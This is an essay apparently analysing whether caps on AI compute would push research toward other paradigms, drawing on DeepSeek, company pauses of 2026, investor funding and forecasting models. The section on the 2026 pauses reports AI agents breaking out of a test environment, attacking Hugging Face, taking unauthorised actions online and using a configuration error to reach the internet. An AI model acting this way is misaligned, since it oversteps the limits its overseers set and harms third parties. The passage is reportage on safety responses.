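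Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the US government issued rules against the practice, which require companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for advanced chips. The rules are meant to limit how far China can use American chips to train its best models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

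### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek, a laboratory founded in 2023 by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of the controls' effects. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the hundreds of earlier experiments. By the rule of thumb for language models, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would have allowed one 30 times larger.

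DeepSeek saved compute and memory in several ways, including a change to attention. To produce each new token, a transformer uses stored records of the earlier tokens, called keys and values, which take up a lot of memory in a long text. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in its V2 model in May 2024, compresses each token's keys and values into a much shorter list of numbers and stores only that list. The model recovers what it needs from the list. The memory saved lets a chip handle longer texts or serve more users at once.

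V3 is also a mixture of experts. After attention, an ordinary transformer passes every token through one large network. Most of V3's layers instead have 256 small networks, and a router picks eight of them for each token (one more handles every token). So the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A model that used all of them would need about 18 times as much compute to train on the same text.

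DeepSeek also made many of the individual operations more efficient. Developers usually did the large multiplications in training with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of them, which halves the data that has to move and can roughly double the speed on suitable chips. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and rounding errors can build up until they spoil the training. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that each block made good use of the available range, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

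The H800's slow connections were also a problem, because the experts sit on different chips and data has to travel between them. DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could be sent to. It also had chips compute on one batch of text while they exchanged data for another.

V3 is still a transformer. Without the compression, the experts and the 8-bit arithmetic, it would be an ordinary one that costs more to train and run. Some of these ideas also predate V3. Google researchers published a language model with a mixture of experts in 2017, and Nvidia had already built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100.

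DeepSeek's later work continued in the same direction. It built R1, released in January 2025, by using reinforcement learning to teach V3 to reason at length. OpenAI had previewed a similar model, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek then developed its own form of sparse attention.

Some Chinese laboratories, such as MiniMax, have changed the architecture more than DeepSeek did, but their hybrids are still language models. In September 2026, after almost four years of controls, none of the leading open models that Tan and colleagues compared used a new paradigm. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have been looking for an alternative to scale. In a job advertisement quoted by CSIS, it called artificial general intelligence "the violent beauty of model x data x computing power".

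The record shows where the laboratories with the most chips and talent put their main effort when they had fewer chips than they wanted. But a small team working on a less conventional architecture would not show up in a comparison of leading models.

### Did scarcity cause it?

A week after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. It said that laboratories with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers could not simply add more chips, so they looked for efficient ways to train. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) reached a more moderate conclusion. It said that DeepSeek got the sophisticated chips it needed through gaps in the controls, but that the constraints encouraged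 the company to innovate in areas that richer competitors had neglected.

There is good evidence that the 2022 chip rules influenced DeepSeek's research. The industry analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow connections, and the rules had limited Chinese buyers to such chips. Lancashire machine makers responded similarly when they altered their carding machines to suit Indian cotton.

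It is harder to show that the controls made DeepSeek or anyone else progress faster. DeepSeek was not very short of chips. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began, when only four other companies in China had that many. DeepSeek then trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally for a year. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the controls came into full effect only in October 2023, fourteen months before V3's release.

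Smuggling weakened the limit further. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. Its industry sources said large operations were under way by early 2024. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis claimed that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including at least 10,000 banned H100s. In 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are also banned. Singh reports this as DePue's own finding, so it should be treated with some caution. If he is right, even the 2026 models are weak evidence of what laboratories do without the best chips.

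The other difficulty is that CSIS and RAND both argue that DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend and that American laboratories were pursuing efficiency too. High-Flyer had worked intensively on fast computing for years, because high-speed traders make money from tiny savings of time.

A rough calculation supports them. RAND describes V3 as a GPT-4-level model, and outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On those figures, DeepSeek matched GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute, 21 months after GPT-4's release. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, we would expect V3 to need about a seventh. V3 was better than the original GPT-4 at many things, so the real gain was larger, but some of it may have come from copying American models (discussed below). One model can't establish a rate, but this doesn't look like the sharp acceleration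 that would be needed for restrictions to backfire.

RAND adds that scarce compute also limits experiments, and that if having less of it led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. The first point is sound and matches what the scaling experiments suggest. The second is weaker, because start-ups also differ from large laboratories in money, staff and data, and because scarce compute can turn researchers toward efficiency even if it is a disadvantage overall.

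DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He also said the restrictions meant Chinese companies had to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Executives have reasons to complain about rules they want lifted, but DeepSeek also had to stop accepting new users for a time in early 2025. The company blamed cyberattacks, though CSIS thinks a shortage of chips is much more likely.

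Analysts disagree about how much the export controls slowed Chinese models. CSIS thinks it entirely possible that China would have been ahead of the United States without them. Christopher Miller concluded in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the controls had badly held back Chinese chipmaking but had "not seriously slowed" improvements in model quality. Huawei, for example, was expected to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had legally imported around a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before. Yet Chinese models scored about as well as American ones on benchmarks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

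Separating these explanations would require a before-and-after comparison like the one in Hanlon's study of cotton patents. Neither Brookings nor RAND compared Chinese research before and after October 2022 in this way. Based on the evidence from Brookings, RAND and CSIS, the controls probably influenced which efficiency problems DeepSeek solved. There is much less reason to think the controls made the field as a whole solve such problems faster.

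### Learning from laboratories that are still scaling

A Chinese laboratory under export controls can learn which ideas work by watching others train larger models, before it uses its own chips on them. Sometimes it can also learn from a larger model directly, through distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately distilled" its models, and CSIS found the evidence quite strong, since early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT when users asked. The problem had not gone away by 30 September 2026, the date of a post listed on OpenAI's *Security* page about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

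Under a worldwide limit on scaling, no laboratory would have a larger model to copy. Restricted laboratories would lose a source of training data and, perhaps more importantly, the knowledge that a certain result is possible. Some of the progress in China that people attribute to ingenuity under scarcity would therefore not happen.

The most reliable way for a laboratory to catch up with a leader is to build the same sort of system more cheaply. If every laboratory had to stop at the same cap, following the leader would get a laboratory no further than that cap, and unusual ideas might look more attractive. The lack of a new paradigm in China is real evidence against the redirection argument, but it would be stronger evidence if Chinese laboratories had not had such a good example to follow.

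Methods developed under restrictions also spread to unrestricted countries. DeepSeek published nearly all its techniques in detail, and American companies began to adopt them. CSIS suggests that these companies could benefit more than DeepSeek, because they can apply the same techniques to far more chips. They usually use the compute they save to train more capable models, rather than reducing their total use.

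The export controls could most plausibly have hastened dangerous AI if scarcity pushed DeepSeek to find a method that nobody else would have found for another year, and the companies with the largest training runs then immediately used it at full scale. A worldwide cap would prevent this, since no one could legally apply the method in a larger run. But the concern applies only if American laboratories would not soon have found the method themselves, and CSIS says they had already privately discovered some of DeepSeek's innovations.

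By late 2026 the restricted laboratories were still behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei supports export controls and runs a competitor, so his estimate is not neutral. It roughly matches the gap in early 2025, when CSIS judged DeepSeek's models comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

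Chinese laboratories have stayed a fairly short distance behind American ones. If scarcity had sped up research enough to outweigh the lost compute, they would probably have pulled ahead by now, at least in some important respect. The remaining gap is consistent with better methods, distillation, and smuggled or rented chips making up for much of the missing hardware but not all of it, though it doesn't show how much each contributes.

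Unlike a cap on single training runs, chip controls also limit experiments. Chinese laboratories might have tried a wider range of approaches if they had faced a cap instead and been free to buy all the chips they could afford.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to that situation, because both companies kept their chips and most of their researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training, and Anthropic stopped some of its own after its models also took unauthorised actions online.

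| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
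| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI's August pause roughly resembled a cap on large runs, since the company put its biggest run on hold and continued with smaller ones. But according to a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the smaller runs were meant for seeing how the models behaved, checking the safeguards and collecting evidence of alignment before going ahead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also increased the compute it uses to understand how its systems reason and act. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a general shift of resources towards safety.

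OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. It fixed the several they found. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI said in its August statement that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, that its new requirements were also slowing the release of models.

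Anthropic revealed its summer pause on 31 August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the pause was temporary and covered reinforcement learning. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Because these engineers had been building products, the move didn't take researchers away from scaling or add any to the search for new algorithms.

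The November delay affected research staff more directly. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. It said no particular incident had led to the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were to follow.

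These are the people whom the redirection argument expects to turn to new algorithms when a large training run is ruled out. Anthropic moved them to safety work instead. It also began to assess the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how easily people could monitor the resulting models, before using those advances in training. A company that does this slows algorithmic progress as well as scaling, at least a little.

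This is limited evidence of how a company would respond to a legal cap. Both companies stopped to fix security and alignment, so it isn't surprising that they moved people to that work. A company facing a cap might have no such problems to fix, but it would have a pretraining team with less to do and investors who still expected better models. Its managers might then move that team to research on algorithms.

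The pauses were also too short to reward a change of research direction, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to return to its existing plan. In its October filing for a stock market listing, it warned investors that delays in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026).

Outsiders also can't see what the remaining researchers did. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continued during Anthropic's delay. Some of that work may well have been on new architectures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The writer still believes the schedule changed, because false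 statements in a stock market filing carry legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, although it was holding back some newer models from general release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the delay, Anthropic's chief executive called a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down enough to proceed safely. He wants limits on, among other things, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic is trying out a rule that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

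Such a delay directly affects work on algorithms, because capability researchers temporarily can't use the newest AI research assistant, while safety researchers still may. In the two-route test, the delay would tend to lower k, and a government could combine it with a compute cap. However, Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and two weeks is a very small part of the time between models.

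Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that slowdowns by American companies can't reduce the risk enough, because making it very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants an international agreement. If an American pause outlasted the lead, Chinese laboratories could overtake American ones by scaling existing methods, so they would have little need for a new paradigm. An agreement that stopped both countries from scaling would remove that option. Neither the export controls nor the pauses of 2026 have tested what researchers would do under such an agreement.

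## What researchers say, and where people and money go

Several well-known AI researchers believe that scaling has drawn people and money away from other approaches. If they are right, a limit on scaling might free some of both for those approaches, and k in the two-route test could be well above 1.

The same researchers often say that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. This claim is about how long scaling would take to produce dangerous AI (S in the test), and it doesn't show that anything is holding back the alternatives.

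### Researchers who say scaling crowds out other work

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by "probably like 5-10 years". By AGI he means AI that can learn new skills efficiently. He thought OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research, and had caused so much excitement about language models that they "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said that in 2015 or 2016 about a thousandth as many people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

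A compute cap would not end the secrecy and might increase it, because better algorithms would become the main way to get ahead and companies would guard them more closely. A simpler explanation for the difference from 2015 is that researchers made the easy discoveries first.

Chollet's preferred alternative is program search, in which a computer combines basic operations into small programs until one fits the examples it has been given. One or two examples can be enough, but the number of possible programs grows rapidly as they get longer. He wanted to use deep learning, the technology behind language models, to suggest which programs to try.

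Six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5 percent with far more compute. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent earlier that year. The o3 result was the largest advance yet on Chollet's test, and it came from the company he had accused of delaying AGI. He called it a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

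He still holds his underlying view. The Decoder reports that he sees 2024 as the year research turned from ever-larger models to "test-time adaptation", in which a model adapts to a problem as it works on it. He points out that GPT-4.5, though much larger than its predecessors, still scored only about 10 percent. On his account, o3 succeeded because of a new method. That interpretation is reasonable, but it means that researchers at a leading scaling company found the method without regulation that gave them a reason to look for it.

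By March 2026 Chollet expected AGI around 2030, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of an interview. He had earlier estimated that OpenAI delayed AGI by 5 to 10 years. If both estimates were right, AGI would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025. That is hard to believe, so his 5 to 10 years is not a good estimate of how much a cap would speed up AGI.

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he co-founded in 2024. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Like Chollet, he said scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", and he thought the field now had more companies than ideas.

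His account supports part of the redirection argument, because he thinks everyone started doing the same thing. But if he is right about the new age of research, companies are turning to new ideas because scaling has become less rewarding, and a legal limit would push them the way they are already going.

Much of that research may also stay close to current methods. Sutskever's examples included a different recipe for pretraining and better "value functions", which estimate how well a task is going before it is finished, so that a model can learn sooner. He said developers could do anything without value functions that they can do with them, only more slowly. He considers the fundamental problem to be that models generalise much worse than people. He seems to have something deeper in mind for that but, like Byrnes, would not discuss his ideas in public.

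Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years. In a New York Times interview dated 26 January 2026 (NYU, 2026), he complained of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley, where he said everyone had to work on the same thing, leaving little room for approaches that might be much more promising in the long run. DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching* reports that he thought more creative Chinese companies could get there first.

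According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he explained the cause at the VivaTech conference in Paris, saying that the laboratories poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk deviating. This is probably the best reason to expect a cap to matter, since a rule that binds every company removes the penalty for deviating.

LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He still considered them a dead end that July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He accepts that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding.

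Meta is an example of what he describes. LeCun had led a research group there for more than a decade, and in 2022, while still at Meta, he introduced the approach his new company uses. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, argued that Meta had stopped looking for the next big shift in AI and was scrambling to match OpenAI. LeCun continued the work at his own company and hired several former Meta colleagues.

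All three men now run or chair companies that would benefit if people stopped believing in scaling, and Chollet was also launching a prize for solving his puzzles when he spoke to Patel. Their interests don't fully explain their views, since LeCun and Chollet both held theirs for years before starting these companies. They also know the field well, and LeCun and Sutskever have each worked inside a large laboratory. But none of them has compared how alternative approaches progressed with and without competition from scaling. They were also describing how scaling affected research when companies were free to scale, not predicting what would happen under a law that stopped it.

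### What scaling gives to other research

Scaling also funds research and provides tools for it. Sutskever observed that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could demonstrate them only on a very small scale, which convinced nobody. He thinks researchers now have enough compute to prove most ideas and don't need the largest amount available. His examples were AlexNet, which used only two graphics chips, and the transformer.

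Patel said the transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that large companies spread their compute over many projects, use much of it to serve customers, and have researchers working on product features. He said SSI had enough compute to prove that its approach was right.

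Eight months later SSI took a large investment from Nvidia. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). This is consistent with his earlier statement to Patel that building the best possible system takes far more compute than proving an idea. But it suggests that even a company founded on new ideas soon wants to scale them, which a low enough cap would prevent.

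Some alternatives also build on language models. Patel described friends who agreed that scaling was not enough for AGI but thought it made the remaining progress possible. They expected it to be fairly easy to add better reasoning to a large model, which already holds a great deal of knowledge. Chollet thought reasoning was the hard part, but he also said that intelligence without a large memory would not be much use. He expected the best solutions to his puzzles to draw on deep learning, and on language models in particular. If he is right, progress on language models makes his own approach easier.

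The main developers of language models also look for new methods. OpenAI did so in its work on o3, and several large developers have adopted hybrid architectures. Neither amounts to a serious search for a new paradigm, and the critics would say that these companies still mostly explore familiar approaches. But a cap would not be what starts their research on algorithms, since they already pay for a lot of it.

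### What larger groups of researchers think

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. So doubts about scaling are common beyond the founders of rival companies.

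That result has limited bearing on the redirection argument. It is unclear whether "current approaches" includes methods such as reasoning at length, which were new at the time. Language models might also become dangerous without reaching AGI. And someone who considers them a dead end could still think a cap would not help develop the alternatives.

AI Impacts asked more directly about the effect of compute in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how much less progress they would have expected over the previous decade if the cost of computing had fallen only half as far, or if researchers had put in half as much effort. They expected substantially less progress in both cases.

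Those answers suggest that restricting compute would slow AI as a whole. But the question held the other inputs fixed, whereas the redirection argument depends on researchers changing what they work on. A better survey would ask people who work on large models what they would do if a law capped training runs, and how much they think they could contribute to something else.

### Companies built on other approaches

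Investors have already put billions of dollars into companies looking for alternatives, without any rule encouraging them to. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* describes a wave of "neolabs", start-ups that pursue research directions they think OpenAI and Anthropic have missed.

SSI is by far the best funded. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its funding at $7 billion and its staff at just over 50 in August. SSI has told outsiders little about its research, except that it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works.

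LeCun's company, AMI Labs, develops world models, which predict the results of an action so that a system can plan. Its models predict in a compressed form that leaves out irrelevant detail. A self-driving car, for example, needs to predict where a bouncing ball will go but not the texture of its surface. AMI had about a dozen researchers in March 2026 and planned to have 50 within six months, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026).

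World Labs, founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, builds AI simulations of physical spaces for uses such as design and robotics. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy it, as Bloomberg's *World Labs’ Fei-Fei Li Is Worth $1.6 Billion After AMD Deal* (2026) reports. Flapping Airplanes wants to build AI that needs far less training data. In its latest funding round, in October, it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

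| Company | Approach | Known funding | Latest reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Mostly secret | $7 billion | About $32 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion, before the new money |
| World Labs | Simulated physical spaces | $1 billion in February 2026 | $8.2 billion |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from less data | $1.18 billion | $6 billion |

Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) also mentions General Intuition, a world-model company that raised $134 million in October 2025. Together the five have raised at least $10 billion, about two thirds of which went to SSI.

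That figure probably overstates how much money is going into new paradigms. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding, according to Financial Express's *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Globes expected SSI's first product to be a language model. If Globes is right, SSI, which has most of the money, may be improving the existing paradigm. The other four companies have raised only about $3.3 billion.

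Even companies that avoid language models can use similar designs. TypeSafe AI, which was not included in the total, raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Its model gives probabilities for decisions instead of writing text, but UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at $7.5 bln valuation* notes that it is still a transformer.

### How much a rule could add

These sums are small compared with the money going into language models. LeCun spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars invested on the assumption that these models will reach human-level intelligence. If that is roughly right, the five companies have raised at most a few percent of that amount. Someone who believes the redirection argument could say that regulation could still redirect a great deal of money.

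But the alternatives don't look especially short of money. AMI launched with about $86 million per researcher, or about $20 million each at its target of 50. SSI had raised up to $140 million per employee. Both companies need some of this money for computers, and smaller projects may well struggle to raise anything. Still, companies with so much money and so few staff are probably held back more by a lack of suitable people and good ideas than by money.

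A cap could free researchers for other work by leaving scaling teams with less to do. Some already switch without a cap. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that Louis Castricato had studied language models for more than seven years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end. The people most convinced that language models are a dead end have the strongest reason to leave before any law forces them to, and they are perhaps the most useful to the alternatives. Those who leave later because of a cap may be less convinced, and would have more experience with very large training runs than with the new approach.

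Limits on scaling could also take money away from alternative approaches. Nvidia has invested in SSI, AMI and Flapping Airplanes, and AMD is buying World Labs. SSI developed its systems on chips from Google, whose parent company is also an SSI investor. Much of the support for other approaches comes from companies that profit from scaling. A strict limit on hardware would reduce chip sales and leave chipmakers with less to invest. A cap on the size of single training runs would hurt chipmakers less, and it might persuade other investors to back new approaches.

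The money already going to alternatives affects both sides of the two-route test. It leaves less for a rule to add, so a very large k is less likely. But it also brings forward the date at which another route might produce dangerous AI without a rule (A), so a smaller k would be enough for a rule to do harm. Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled in nine months. If investors' enthusiasm lasts, the alternatives might already have far more people and money by the time a cap is introduced in 2028 than they would if one were introduced today.

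## Simulations of a halt in compute growth

Forecasters build mathematical models of AI research to estimate when AI systems will reach certain abilities, and they can use the same models to estimate roughly what would happen if compute stopped growing. In one set of simulations from 2026, a halt at the start of 2027 delayed the automation of coding by about nine years, while a halt at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about one year.

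Most such models are poorly suited to estimating k because they treat AI research as a single line of work. They can be used to estimate how much a halt would slow progress on the current path, but they don't provide a date for any other path.

### How the models work

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI roughly as

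Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the efficiency of current algorithms and Ȧ is how fast it improves. K is experiment compute, L is the labour of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. It is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out, so steady progress there takes more and more research. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

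The function F combines compute and labour into a single quantity, research effort. In its Cobb-Douglas form it is

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

where γ is between 0 and 1, and 1 percent more compute raises effort by γ percent. If γ is 0.5, a laboratory that lost 90 percent of its experiment compute could restore its effort by employing ten times as many researchers. This form fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses it, but acknowledges that companies might do better to invest more in scientists if compute can't replace them so easily.

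The CES form (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows other values of σ:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

For an illustration, take γ as 0.5 and start with one unit each of compute and labour.

| σ | Effort after losing 90% of compute | Researchers needed to make up the loss | Effort with full compute and 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% of the original | No number is enough | 2 times the original |
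| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many | 10 times |
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times as many | 30 times |

σ measures how easily researchers can substitute for compute. When it is below 1, compute can become a bottleneck. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the research effort of a laboratory that kept all its compute, because they would spend their time waiting for experiments. When σ is above 1, people who leave scaling teams can make up for much of the lost compute, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. Therefore, a limit on hardware is more likely to backfire if σ is high.

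The simplest model, in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), leaves out researchers and assumes that only experiment compute improves algorithms. It forecasts the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to measure progress. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, the paper projected that the first AI with a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. For an AI that completes one-month tasks 80 percent of the time, the delay was seven years.

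Including researchers changes the result little. With an earlier estimate that gives labour twice the weight of compute in research effort, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. Staff numbers at OpenAI have grown only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than compute, so they explain little of the time horizon's past growth. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would eventually cut the growth of the time horizon by about 90 percent.

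Whitfill and colleagues checked one of the model's predictions by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developers used much the same methods for every size. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

### The AI Futures run

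*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains a more detailed model, the AI Futures Model, built by a group of forecasters. They extrapolate METR's time horizon and guess how long a horizon an AI would need to do all of a leading company's coding, which would make it an "automated coder". The model simulates how quickly the company develops one through larger training runs and better algorithms. Research effort depends on experiment compute, coding labour (human or AI) and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters acknowledge that only some of the numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

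In early 2026, one member of the group used the model in an online discussion about a proposed American moratorium on new data centres. The simulation used the parameters of another member, Daniel Kokotajlo, and halted growth in both training compute and experiment compute.

| Compute growth | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
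| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

The forecaster also checked the 2039 result with a rough calculation by hand. The group assumes, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times more experiment compute gives about 2.5 times more research effort (an exponent of about 0.4). A hundred times more coding labour only doubles research effort, but the forecaster raised this to a tripling to allow for other research staff.

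Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and the workforce about twofold. The group expects these rates to slow to about 2 and 1.5 by 2030. Using values in between, the extra compute raises research effort by about 40 percent a year and the extra people raise it by about 15 percent. The share of growth that comes from compute is then

ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7

or about 70 percent. Without it, research effort would grow at only 30 percent of its former rate. Algorithmic progress would gradually slow by the same proportion, and the forecaster estimated that it would average about half its normal speed over the first 12 years. The calculation also implies that larger training runs would have provided about half of all progress, and those stop too. Half of half is a quarter, so progress that would have taken three years takes about twelve.

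The timing of a halt matters so much because a halt stops growth but leaves laboratories with the chips they already have. If experiment compute would otherwise have tripled every year, a laboratory one year into the halt has a third of the compute it would have had, and with an exponent of 0.4 its research effort is about 35 percent lower. After three years it has one twenty-seventh of the compute, and its effort is about 73 percent lower. In the 2029 case, the automated coder was only 1.2 years away, so it arrives before most of this shortfall builds up. Laboratories also have two more years of accumulated chips by then.

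The estimate of a nine-year delay may be out of date. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the new date is right, a halt at the start of 2027 would come about a year and a half before the automated coder, and the delay could be much closer to one year than to nine.

A halt in compute growth only slows progress on the current path, whereas the rule in the earlier two-route test stopped it completely. For simplicity, this comparison treats the automated coder as the dangerous system. Without a halt, it arrives a little over three years after the start of 2027. If another route would take ten years, a halt would have to make work on that route more than three times as fast for a dangerous system to arrive sooner.

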